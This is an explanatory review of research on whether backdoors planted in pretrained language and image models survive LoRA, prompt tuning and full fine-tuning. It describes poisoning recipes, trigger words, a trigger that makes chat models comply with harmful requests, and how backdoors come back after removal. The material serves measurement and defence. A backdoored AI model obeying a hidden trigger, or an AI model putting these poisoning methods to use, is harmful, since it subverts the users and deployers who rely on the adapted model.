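# How fine-tuning choices keep or erase backdoors inherited from pretrained models

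## Backdoored pretrained models and the ways they are adapted

A pretrained model is a neural network that its makers trained on a large, general body of text or images and then published so that other people can adapt it to narrower tasks, such as sorting film reviews or recognising road signs. This adaptation is called fine-tuning. Practitioners start from somebody else's model because most of them lack the computing power to train a large network from scratch. They download a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes, and whoever produced the file could have set any of them to any value.

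A backdoor is a hidden rule in those weights. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance, called the target label. An attacker who plants a backdoor before release hopes it will still work after someone else has trained the model further for their own purpose. If it does, that person's model has an inherited backdoor. How often backdoors survive depends heavily on which weights that person trains, for how long and on what data.

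In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in BERT, a language model often fine-tuned for classification, and then fine-tuned it on ordinary film reviews to tell positive from negative. One test review complains about a lifeless film on "the most heinous man who ever lived", and the model gave it a 0.10% probability of being positive. Inserting the letters "cf" before "lifeless", which a human reader would take for a typo, raised the probability to 100%. In another run, Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, as triggers, and the model classified every negative test review into which they inserted the names as positive.

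In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoored detector of American traffic signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

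### How the rule gets into the weights

An attacker who controls the training has an easy recipe. Gu and colleagues took a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on copies of them, gave the copies the label they wanted, put them in among the clean images and trained on the lot. Training of this kind minimises the sum of two losses (a loss measures how far the model's answers lie from the desired ones), which Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write roughly as follows:

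θ_p = the θ that minimises the average of L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x\*; θ), y_b)

Here f(x; θ) is the output of a network with weights θ on a clean input x, y is the correct label, x\* is an input containing the trigger, and y_b is the target label. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs, and the second trains it to output the target label when the trigger is present. In a test on handwritten digits, where the trigger was a bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in one corner, the attack worked even though only 10% of the training images were poisoned.

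*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that poisoned data can also reach a well-meaning publisher through open datasets, web scraping and data vendors. These sources provide too much data to inspect sample by sample, and a deep network can memorise a few odd samples without getting noticeably worse at the rest.

An attacker can also change weights directly. Gu and colleagues found groups of units in their sign detector that fired only when the trigger was present, and multiplied the weights feeding them by factors of up to 100 to strengthen the effect. BERT represents each word by a vector, and Kurita and colleagues replaced the trigger word's vector with the average of the vectors of ten words associated with the target class before training on poisoned data. Because attackers often combine the two methods, the usual terms depend on what the victim receives.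 *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) explicitly distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim gets a tampered dataset, from weight poisoning, where the victim gets a tampered model. The supplier of a tampered model need not be its original maker. *BadEncoder* (2021), on backdoored image models, also considers a third party who adds a backdoor to a clean model and republishes it, for instance on GitHub.

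Someone who downloads a pretrained model will normally test its accuracy on held-out data, and a backdoored model passes because those data contain no triggers. Gu and colleagues ran 90 versions of one digit attack, and the error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than a clean network's and sometimes lower. Inspecting the architecture doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the backdoor is stored in the weights of a standard network. A checksum proves only that the file is the one the source published. Kurita and colleagues detected some of their own attacks by trying every word in the vocabulary as a possible trigger and looking for rare words that flipped the label nearly every time. The triggers stood out on sentiment and toxicity but were harder to distinguish on spam, where the attack was weaker. A search that tries words one at a time could also miss a trigger made of several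 words.

### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can prepare for a victim's fine-tuning depends on what they know about it. Some attackers have the downstream dataset itself, for example when the victim fine-tunes on a public benchmark. Kurita and colleagues call this full data knowledge, and their attacker still does not know the learning rate or other training settings. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same term for an attacker who can also access the training process, perhaps because the victim outsourced it. Results reported under this label are therefore not always comparable.

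More often the attacker can guess the task but not the data, so they poison the model on a proxy dataset, a stand-in for the data the victim will use. Both papers use IMDb film reviews as the proxy for SST-2, a set of much shorter film-review sentences. Zhao and colleagues call this full task knowledge, but they also use SST-2 as the proxy for CoLA, a dataset for a different task, judging whether sentences are grammatical.

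*BadPre* (2021) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the downstream task and has no control once the victim has the model. Such an attacker has no label to target, but can tie the trigger to a fixed output vector instead. In a text classifier built on BERT, the pretrained model computes one vector for the whole input, and a small new layer, the head, turns it into label scores. *LMSanitator* (2023) describes an attacker who trains the model to produce a vector close to the preset one for triggered inputs and normal vectors for clean inputs. After fine-tuning, the head will assign the preset vector to some class, but the attacker cannot know which one beforehand. That class may not suit the attacker, so *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) plants several triggers with different vectors, in the hope that each is assigned to a different class. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*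 (2024) considers task-agnostic attacks the more severe threat because one poisoned model can compromise many unrelated applications.

### Which parameters move

The user, for their part, chooses which numbers to train. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library for economical ways of doing this, has a general formula that, lightly rewritten, reads:

Φ\* = the Φ that minimises L(data; Θ, Φ)

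Θ stands for the frozen pretrained parameters, and Φ stands for the parameters that training changes, which may be new or a subset of the pretrained ones. Each way of adapting a model, called an adaptation regime, corresponds to a different choice of Φ. In the table, θ also means the pretrained weights, and h means the activations, the intermediate values passed between layers.

| Regime | Formula | What training changes |
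|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | g(x) = C f(x; θ) + b | C and b, a new output layer |
| Prompt tuning | g(x) = f([P; X]; θ) | P, vectors placed before the input vectors X |
| Prefix tuning | h_i = P_i at prefix positions i; the frozen model computes h_i elsewhere | P, activations at every layer |
| Adapters | h' = h + U σ(D h) | U and D, small inserted layers |
| LoRA | W' = W + sBA, with s = α/r | A and B, two thin matrices |
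| Full fine-tuning | θ' = θ + Δθ | every weight |

In linear probing, the user trains only a linear classifier on the network's outputs. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) notes that the method "simply inherits the frozen pretrained features". It therefore also inherits anything an attacker has built into those features.

Language models first turn each word or word fragment into a vector. Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, puts a few extra vectors in front and trains only those. For the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. Prefix tuning, which Li and Liang (2021) describe in *Prefix-Tuning*, trains the activations at the prefix positions in every layer, and the frozen model then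 computes all later positions from a context that includes them. In their tests, the trained parameters numbered about 0.1% of those in the model.

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) describes adapters, which are layers inserted into a pretrained model. Each adapter reduces the d activations at a point in the network to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function σ, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original activations. With biases, an adapter has 2md + d + m parameters. Adapters start near zero, so the model begins training as a close copy of the pretrained one. Houlsby and colleagues also train new layer-normalisation parameters and a new output layer for each task, so the rest of the model is not entirely frozen.

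*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the pretrained d × k matrix W fixed and trains two matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), where the rank r is small. The adapted matrix is W' = W + sBA, where s is a constant. B starts at zero, so W' equals W at the first step. After training, the user can add sBA to W and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. Subtracting sBA later recovers W.

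Full fine-tuning of a 768 × 768 weight matrix, where 768 is the width of the smaller standard BERT, trains 589,824 parameters. LoRA trains r(n_in + n_out) parameters, where r is the rank and n_in and n_out are the matrix's input and output sizes (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). At rank 8 that is 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288, one forty-eighth as many. The gap is wider over a whole model because Hu and colleagues apply LoRA only to attention matrices. For RoBERTa base, a relative of BERT, they list 0.3 million trained parameters, against 125 million under full fine-tuning. After LoRA's update is merged into the matrix, all 589,824 entries may differ from the originals, but the difference has rank 8 at most, which rules out most of the changes that full fine-tuning could make.

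Training only a small share of a model's parameters can still change its behaviour substantially. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the prompts of Lester and colleagues matched full fine-tuning of the largest T5 model with over 20,000 times fewer trained parameters.

### Attack success, clean accuracy and forgetting

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Kurita and colleagues count only triggered inputs whose true label is not the target, and call the result the label flip rate. Without that restriction, a positive review correctly classified as positive would count as a successful attack. Their never-poisoned classifiers still flipped some triggered inputs through ordinary mistakes, 4.2% for sentiment and 7.3% for toxicity. One poisoned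 sentiment model reached a label flip rate of 100% with a clean accuracy of 92.3%, against 92.9% for the never-poisoned model. Determining whether a backdoor has survived downstream training also requires the ASR from before that training.

Clean fine-tuning, or downstream training on data without triggers, can gradually erase a backdoor through catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose earlier learning as it trains on something new. Updates for the new task change weights that encoded the backdoor, and nothing in the clean data restores them.

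Houlsby and colleagues present freezing a model's shared weights as a way to prevent forgetting, because the model then has "perfect memory of previous tasks". Freezing also preserves any weights that encode a backdoor, although a trained prompt or adapter may still change how the model responds to an input containing the trigger.

### Inherited, injected and adapter-borne backdoors

An inherited backdoor is in the model before the user trains it, so it can be there even if the user's own data is clean. In an early example, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of American traffic signs and retrained its last three layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was present.

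An injected backdoor arrives during downstream training, when someone poisons the user's data or runs the training for the user, so the pretrained model can be clean. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey of attacks on language models that attackers frequently target this phase. Under parameter-efficient tuning (the family that includes prompts, adapters and LoRA), the poisoned data write the backdoor's rule into the small trained set Φ. Training few parameters spares a backdoor already in the model, but it probably makes a new one harder to inject, because the poisoned data have less room to write the rule. A finding that LoRA "resists" backdoors, or is "vulnerable" to them, is hard to use without knowing whether the experimenters tested inherited or injected backdoors.

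An adapter-borne backdoor comes inside a LoRA module or trained prompt that the user downloads and attaches. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes the growing number of ready-made LoRA modules on the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging Face. If the base model is clean, detaching the module removes the backdoor. But if someone merges the module into the base weights and publishes the result, the next user downloads what looks like an ordinary pretrained model and inherits the backdoor.

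## What it means for a backdoor to survive, and how survival is measured

Downstream training can leave an inherited backdoor intact, suppressed or gone. If it is intact, the trigger still produces the target output. If it is suppressed, the trigger no longer works, but the weights retain enough of the link between trigger and output that a little further training or a slightly altered trigger can bring the output back. If it is gone, the model is no easier to backdoor again than one that was never poisoned. An attack success rate (ASR) of 1% after fine-tuning rules out an intact backdoor but doesn't show whether the backdoor is suppressed or gone.

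The attack success rate (ASR) often declines gradually. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in small image classifiers and then fine-tuned the classifiers repeatedly on clean images. The ASR fell over a series of updates. A weakened backdoor is also harder for scanning tools to detect reliably. Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change to the input that pushes every image into one class, assumes that a backdoor works nearly every time. When Li, Bhagoji and colleagues lowered the assumed success rate to 50%, the tool's average score for clean models rose to 2.27, above the cutoff of 2 for flagging a backdoor.

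### Which inputs to count

ASR depends heavily on which triggered inputs are counted. Suppose an attacker's target label is "positive" and the test set is 1,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. If fine-tuning has erased the backdoor completely, and the classifier is right about 90% of each class with or without the trigger, it still labels 450 positive reviews and 50 negative ones as positive. The ASR over all 1,000 reviews is therefore 50%. The label flip rate, which excludes reviews that were already positive, is 50 out of 500, or 10%.

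*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also reruns published attacks and defences, uses a stricter count. The count includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and whose label is not the target. In the example, that gives 0 out of 450.

The drawback is that the pool of inputs now depends on the model. One of their experiments used BadEdit, an attack that edits a few weight matrices directly, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had to sort news stories into four topics. The ASR was 40.0% without a defence and 9.5% when they first trained the model with a defence called Vaccine. The lower ASR doesn't show that the defence worked, because clean accuracy also fell from 32.3% to 12.6%, half of what guessing would achieve, and a classifier that is wrong on most inputs leaves few to count.

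For chat models, attack success rate (ASR) often means the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Li, Liu and colleagues detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so a reply that contains no such phrase counts as a successful attack even if it doesn't answer the request. They recommend also reporting a classifier's judgement of whether the output is harmful.

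Some attacks plant several triggers. If T is the set of triggers and ASR(t) the success rate of trigger t, there are two ways to summarise them:

ASR_avg = (1/|T|) × the sum of ASR(t) over all t in T

ASR_max = the largest ASR(t) for any t in T

If one of six triggers always works and the other five work 10% of the time, the average success rate is 25% and the maximum is 100%. An attacker who can query the finished model will find the working trigger and use only that one, so the maximum is the better measure of risk. But the maximum can also be high by chance, so it should be compared with a clean model's maximum over the same triggers.

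For attacks with several triggers, Li, Liu and colleagues report averages, which can hide a trigger that still works. In one test of inherited backdoors, they took versions of RoBERTa that carried POR or NeuBA, two task-agnostic backdoors, and trained adapters or LoRA on clean sentiment or news data. The ASR was between 99.7% and 100% in all eight combinations. When they repeated the training with Obliviate, a defence that amplifies some neurons and regularises attention during tuning, the ASR fell to between 4.0% and 43.3% with adapters, but ranged from 10.3% to 100% with LoRA. If the 43.3% is an average over triggers, one of them may still work every time.

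### Comparing before and after

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, measure survival relative to the starting point:

persistence ratio = ASR after downstream training / ASR before it

The ratio doesn't show how well the backdoor worked in the first place. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a BadEdit backdoor had an ASR of 53% before clean fine-tuning and 54% after it, which is reported as 100% persistence. P-Trojan, the same paper's own attack, fell from 100% to 67%, a ratio of 67%, in a harsher test where the user went on to retrain every weight on code and mathematics. BadEdit has the higher ratio, but the P-Trojan trigger still worked on more inputs. The ASR after training matters to anyone deploying the model, while the ratio is more useful for studying forgetting. Reporting the ASR before and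 after training lets readers use either measure.

Small differences between such figures mean little. Cui and colleagues report ASR only in whole percentages, which suggests they used about 100 triggered test inputs. With that many inputs, an ASR near 54% has a standard error of about five points.

When a user updates a model repeatedly, how long a backdoor lasts may matter more than how strong it is after one update. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues define γ-survivability as the largest number of updates after poisoning ends for which the ASR stays above a threshold γ. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then repeatedly fine-tuned them on clean images. With each update, they rotated the digits by another 4° or shifted the photographs' colours a little further. They set γ at 0.5, followed each backdoor for 14 updates and averaged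 the results over five separately trained models.

A threshold can exaggerate small differences. A backdoor whose ASR drops to 51% at the first update and stays there scores 14, but it would score 0 if the ASR dropped to 49% instead. The score also depends on how much training counts as one update, since one long round can change the model more than several short ones. For someone who adapts a model once, γ-survivability only shows whether the ASR is still above γ.

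### Subtracting what a clean model does

Never-poisoned classifiers also give the target label to some triggered inputs, as Kurita and colleagues found. Call that rate b. The way to measure it is to adapt a clean copy of the pretrained model in the same way and test it on the same triggered inputs. Suppose the backdoor controls a share s of the inputs and the model treats the rest as a clean model would. Then ASR = s + (1 − s)b, and solving for s gives the corrected figure:

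s = (ASR − b) / (1 − b)

With an ASR of 60% and b at 20%, s is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 50%. The formula assumes that a clean model is as likely to get an input wrong when the backdoor controls it as when it doesn't. Without that assumption, s could be anywhere from 40%, if the backdoor controls none of the inputs that a clean model would get wrong, to 60%, if it controls all of them.

The correction matters most when little of the backdoor is left. An ASR that falls from 100% to 24% has a persistence ratio of 24%, but if b is 20%, the corrected ASR after training is only 5%. The corrected ASR becomes unstable when b is very high. At b = 80%, a one-point error in the measured ASR moves the corrected ASR by five points.

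One reason for a high b is that the trigger changes the correct answer. Adding a cheerful sentence to a hostile review may make the review genuinely mixed. On CoLA, which tests whether sentences are grammatical, a stray token makes a good sentence ungrammatical, so if the target label is "ungrammatical", that answer is correct. Testing a clean model on triggered inputs reveals this problem, as does asking people to label a sample of them.

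For models that write text, another useful baseline is how often the same model produces the target behaviour without the trigger, which Li, Liu and colleagues call ASR_clean. They fine-tuned five models on 440 examples, 20 of which began with a Shakespearean quotation and taught the model to comply with harmful requests after it. They then trained each model on 50 refusals of harmful requests, a step they call realignment. The backdoor was injected during fine-tuning rather than inherited, but measuring its survival poses the same problem.

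| Model | ASR with trigger, before → after realignment | ASR without trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
| Llama 3B, base | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama 3B, instruction-tuned | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen 4B, instruction-tuned | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

After realignment, the base 3B Llama model complied with every harmful request with or without the quotation, so the trigger no longer made any difference. The triggered ASR alone would still count the backdoor as fully surviving. The base 1B model complied with most requests from the start. Using its untriggered rate as b gives a corrected ASR of 27% before realignment and 53% after, but with 50 test requests, a single answer changes the 27% figure by about nine points.

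The results for the instruction-tuned models are easier to interpret because neither model complied without the trigger. Realignment nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen but did not weaken it in Llama. The paper that introduced this attack had concluded, based on one 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that such backdoors generally resist realignment.

### Backdoors that come back after apparent removal

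Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether a low ASR means that a backdoor is gone. They used four attacks to backdoor image classifiers, poisoning 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and then applied five published removal methods. ANP prunes neurons; I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the model on clean images in modified ways; and BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

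Next, they ran a retuning test, training each cleaned model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned, depending on the attack. They did the same to a never-poisoned model and to one cleaned by "exact purification", which is fine-tuning on images that contain the real trigger but have correct labels. This requires already knowing the trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR across the four attacks.

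| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.6–0.9% | 0.2–8.1% |
| Exact purification | 0.5–3.4% | 0.4–4.9% |
| ANP | 0.3–4.2% | 54.9–100% |
| I-BAU | 1.6–5.8% | 94.0–100% |
| FT-SAM | 2.0–4.8% | 72.2–100% |
| FST | 0.4–0.8% | 85.5–100% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.0–2.6% | 68.6–100% |

The row for the never-poisoned model is the baseline for the others, because any model will learn a backdoor given enough poisoned images. Min and colleagues note that ten images with the BadNets patch would already have raised a clean model's ASR considerably. Because so few poisoned images were used, a quick recovery is good evidence that the cleaned models still held most of the rule.

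To see where the backdoor remained, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each backdoored model with those of its cleaned version. For models cleaned by the five methods, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. The usual methods seem to stop soon after the trigger stops working, while the weights are still close to the backdoored ones. Min and colleagues therefore designed a defence, Path-Aware Minimization, which computes each update at a point partway back towards the backdoored weights, so that training has to move further away from them. With this defence, the ASR after retuning was between 2.7% and 8.3%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points.

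Retuning requires changing the model's weights, which an attacker usually can't do after the victim has deployed it. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small network to add a faint, image-specific pattern to triggered images, so that the cleaned model would respond to them as its retuned copy did. This raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average across the five removal methods, and the patterns had little effect on models that had never been poisoned. Training the network requires a retuned copy of the cleaned model, so the attacker needs the cleaned model's weights or a good stand-in. Patterns made for one removal method had an average ASR of 32% on models cleaned by the others.

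These are small image classifiers, and the methods aim to remove backdoors, whereas ordinary clean fine-tuning is done without knowing of any backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning probably leaves suppressed backdoors too, since nothing in it pushes the weights away from the backdoor's rule. Cui and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this. One backdoor had an ASR of 4% after a round of clean sentiment training and 17% after a further clean round that mixed sentiment data with code and mathematics. The target output was a refusal to answer, so a sentiment classifier's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to explain the rise.

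### Where comparisons go wrong

A defence can easily achieve a low ASR by destroying the model's accuracy on clean inputs. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that only about 48% of those from AI conferences and 39% of those from security conferences reported clean accuracy. They also reran a selection of defences. On ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, only one brought the ASR to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66–80%. The others left the ASR high or drove clean accuracy close to zero.

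Comparisons between adaptation regimes have a milder form of the same problem. In the test where P-Trojan's ASR fell to 67%, the model's accuracy on clean sentiment data was 81%. When the user mixed some of that sentiment data back into the training, accuracy was 88% and the ASR was 100%. Without that data, the model partly forgot the sentiment task as well as the backdoor, so the 67% partly reflects a worse classifier. A fair comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning would use settings that reach the same clean accuracy, or plot ASR against clean accuracy over a range of settings.

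Undertraining can make a backdoor look more or less durable than it is. If the user's training stops before the model has learned the new task, the backdoor may survive only because the weights have barely moved. A backdoor may also disappear because the attack never planted it properly. Cui and colleagues gave several attacks the same number of training steps, and the simple BadNets-style one reached an ASR of only 46% on Qwen2.5-1.5B before any clean training. Its ASR then fell to 0%, but we can't tell from this how a fully planted version would have fared.

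Random variation is a particular concern with task-agnostic backdoors because a different random start can lead the new head to assign the attacker's preset vector to a different class. The same backdoor may therefore look effective in one run and harmless in another. Min and colleagues averaged over three random seeds, but an average is misleading if some runs end near 0% attack success and others near 100%, so the individual results are worth reporting too.

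Results on small models and simple data may not carry over to larger models and more complex data. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Li, Liu and colleagues reran an attack that poisons a model in one language and is meant to work in others. On models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, its ASR was 0% in all 24 cross-language tests. The attack's inventors had reported an ASR generally above 90% across languages on larger models, including GPT-4o.

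Testing only the original trigger and the exact target can also miss a backdoor. Li, Liu and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that makes a model write negatively about Joe Biden, but none of their models did. About 70% of the answers about Biden were positive, against almost none for comparable topics. An ASR that counted only the intended negative answers would have been 0%, even though the topic clearly changed the models' behaviour. The researchers suspect that the poisoned data, which GPT-5.1 wrote, had a different slant from the original data.

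A defence may also work only against the kind of attack it was designed for. When Li, Liu and colleagues tested defences from one stage (before, during or after fine-tuning) against attacks from another, the defences rarely worked. According to Abad and colleagues, only about 58% of the defence papers they reviewed addressed attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

### What a sound protocol would report

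In the basic experiment, the researcher adapts a backdoored and a clean version of the same pretrained model in exactly the same way. For each version, the researcher should report clean accuracy and the label flip rate before and after training, along with the number of triggered test inputs. If there are several triggers, the researcher should list the rate for each, with the maximum and the average. The clean version supplies b for the corrected ASR. Measuring at several points during training, as well as at the end, shows whether the ASR has levelled off or is still falling.

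If the ASR ends up near b, a retuning test should follow, in which both adapted models are trained on the same few poisoned examples. There is good reason to call the backdoor gone only if the backdoored model relearns the rule no faster than the clean model learns it. Variants of the trigger and an attack designed for the adaptation regime are also worth testing. Comparing three regimes with three random seeds each takes 18 downstream training runs across the backdoored and clean models, before any retuning.

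Someone who has downloaded a model can measure its clean accuracy, but not its ASR or label flip rate, because those require knowing the trigger. They can plant their own backdoor in a copy, adapt the copy as planned, and measure how much of the backdoor remains. This test shows how well one known backdoor survives their training, but an attacker may have built a more durable one.

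## Full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient tuning compared

Zhao and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that defines full task knowledge, planted the same kinds of backdoor in several language models, tuned each poisoned model on clean data in five ways, and measured the ASR each time. Most of the backdoors still worked almost perfectly after parameter-efficient tuning. Full fine-tuning weakened most of them, but by very different amounts.

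### The five-way comparison

The main models were BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, which have a few hundred million parameters each, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion. To plant a backdoor, Zhao and colleagues trained all of a model's weights on a proxy dataset that included 800 to 1,500 poisoned examples. They used clean-label poisoning, which adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so an inspector would find no wrong labels in the poisoned data.

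The attacks used three triggers: the letters "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a grammatical pattern in which the sentence opens with a subordinate clause. Every attack had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% before the downstream training, so a low ASR afterwards can't be due to a badly planted backdoor. IMDb was the proxy for SST-2. MR, another set of film reviews, was the proxy for CR, which contains customer reviews.

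The five regimes were full fine-tuning, LoRA at rank 8, prompt tuning, P-tuning v1 and P-tuning v2. P-tuning v1 trains vectors in the input, much like prompt tuning, and P-tuning v2 trains vectors at every layer, much like prefix tuning. The learning rate varied by regime, from 0.00002 to 0.002, so the comparison is between regimes with different settings. The table gives the ASR for the word and sentence triggers after clean tuning, in per cent.

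| Model and trigger | SST-2, full | SST-2, LoRA | SST-2, prompt | CR, full | CR, LoRA | CR, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 77.63 | 99.70 | 98.78 | 43.17 | 92.58 | 95.22 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 99.78 | 27.72 | 84.20 | 95.22 |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 13.75 | 99.74 | 100 | 46.08 | 99.93 | 95.01 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 97.76 | 20.30 | 98.82 | 98.40 |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 33.66 | 100 | 100 | 99.58 | 100 | 100 |
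| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 100 | 90.23 | 100 | 100 |

In all twelve settings, the ASR was higher after LoRA or prompt tuning than after full fine-tuning. RoBERTa with the sentence trigger on SST-2 gives the clearest comparison, because its accuracy on clean reviews was almost the same after full fine-tuning (95.60%) and LoRA (95.68%). Its ASR was 9.35% after full fine-tuning and 87.09% after LoRA. Other pairs are less well matched. For example, LLaMA with the "mn" trigger had a clean accuracy of 92.20% on SST-2 after full fine-tuning and 95.94% after LoRA.

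P-tuning v1 mostly behaved like prompt tuning, while P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters, sometimes erased much more of the backdoor.

Full fine-tuning and LoRA gave closer results with the grammatical trigger. On SST-2, the ASR was 47–68% after full fine-tuning and 71–79% after LoRA. On CR, it was 83–91% after full fine-tuning and 94–97% after LoRA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data may already contain sentences with this structure, which would weaken the trigger under any regime because the clean examples pair it with correct labels.

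A classifier may also misjudge these rewritten sentences without any backdoor. Zhao and colleagues trained never-poisoned models but report only their accuracy, not how often triggered inputs received the target label. The missing baseline matters less for the word and sentence triggers. The never-poisoned RoBERTa was wrong on about 5% of SST-2 reviews. If it also gave the target label to about 5% of triggered reviews, the corrected ASR for the sentence trigger after full fine-tuning would be under 5%.

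Zhao and colleagues propose a defence that relies on the backdoor surviving further tuning. They assigned random labels to the clean training examples and tuned the poisoned model on those, usually with P-tuning v1. A model can't learn to classify reviews from random labels, so its confidence on clean reviews stayed low, but it remained very confident when the trigger was present. The defence rejects any input on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold of about 0.7. For LLaMA tuned with LoRA on SST-2, it reduced the ASR from 100% to 0% for both the word and sentence triggers, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. It worked less well on BERT with the sentence trigger, where the ASR was still 17.82% and clean accuracy fell by six points.

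### How much full fine-tuning varies

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, compare full fine-tuning with LoRA and several other methods in one table. In the SST-2 and CR columns, the ASR after full fine-tuning ranges from 9.35% (RoBERTa with the sentence trigger on SST-2) to 99.58% (LLaMA with "mn" on CR). It was below 50% in eight of the twelve settings but below 10% in only one. These figures are the same as those in the table above, for a reason explained below.

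It is hard to predict the result from the model or the dataset. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have nearly the same architecture and size, but with the trigger "mn" on SST-2 their ASRs were 77.63% and 13.75%. Model size doesn't explain the variation either, since the ASR of the much larger LLaMA lies between theirs. Changing the downstream dataset from SST-2 to CR lowered the ASR for BERT with both triggers and raised it for RoBERTa and LLaMA. CR's smaller size may help explain the increases, since each pass through it makes fewer updates and could leave more of a backdoor in place, but it doesn't explain why BERT's backdoors were weaker.

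Zhao and colleagues also tested two other models with 7 billion parameters, MPT and Vicuna, using "mn" and SST-2. After full fine-tuning, the ASR was 32.78% for MPT, 33.66% for LLaMA and 98.57% for Vicuna, even though Vicuna is a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. After LoRA, the ASR was 100% for all three.

Planting more than one trigger also seems to help the attacker. When Zhao and colleagues poisoned BERT with a mixture of "mn" and the sentence, the ASR after full fine-tuning on SST-2 was 94.61%, compared with 77.63% and 68.24% when they planted the triggers separately. They tested this on only one model and one dataset, so the increase could be partly due to chance.

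### Why the 2026 table is not a replication

The two papers provide only one independent confirmation that LoRA preserves backdoors and full fine-tuning often doesn't. Luong and Chen give 18 ASRs for full fine-tuning and 18 for LoRA, including those for CoLA, the grammaticality dataset. All 36 match the 2024 figures to two decimal places. Separate training runs would not agree this closely, because a different random seed alone would usually change some of the numbers.

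Luong and Chen explain in an appendix that they took the results for full fine-tuning, LoRA and three input filters directly from Zhao and colleagues. The papers therefore contain one set of measurements comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, and a review that counts both papers would count the same experiments twice.

Some of the copied results also come from a different experiment. The full fine-tuning and LoRA figures in the main table come from Zhao and colleagues' proxy-data experiment, in which the attacker poisoned the model with a proxy for the victim's dataset. For LLaMA on SST-2, however, the results for input filters match those from the experiment in which the attacker used the victim's own dataset. These filters try to remove a trigger before the text reaches the model, for example by translating it into German and back. One filter, SCPD, rewrites each input using a fixed sentence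 structure. Its ASR against the sentence trigger is 53.79% in the 2026 table but was 27.72% in the proxy-data experiment, so the filter looks less effective than it should.

Luong and Chen add some evidence from their own training runs, in which they poisoned their own copies of the models and tested three variants of LoRA called PiSSA, DoRA and OLoRA. These variants change how LoRA's matrices are initialized or how the update is applied to the weights. Testing each variant on three models, two triggers and two sentiment datasets gave 36 results. The ASR was 83% or higher in 30 of them and between 35% and 72% in the other six. Three of those six were for BERT with the trigger "mn" on SST-2, where the ASR was 42.57% with PiSSA, 56.11% with DoRA and 35.09% with OLoRA.

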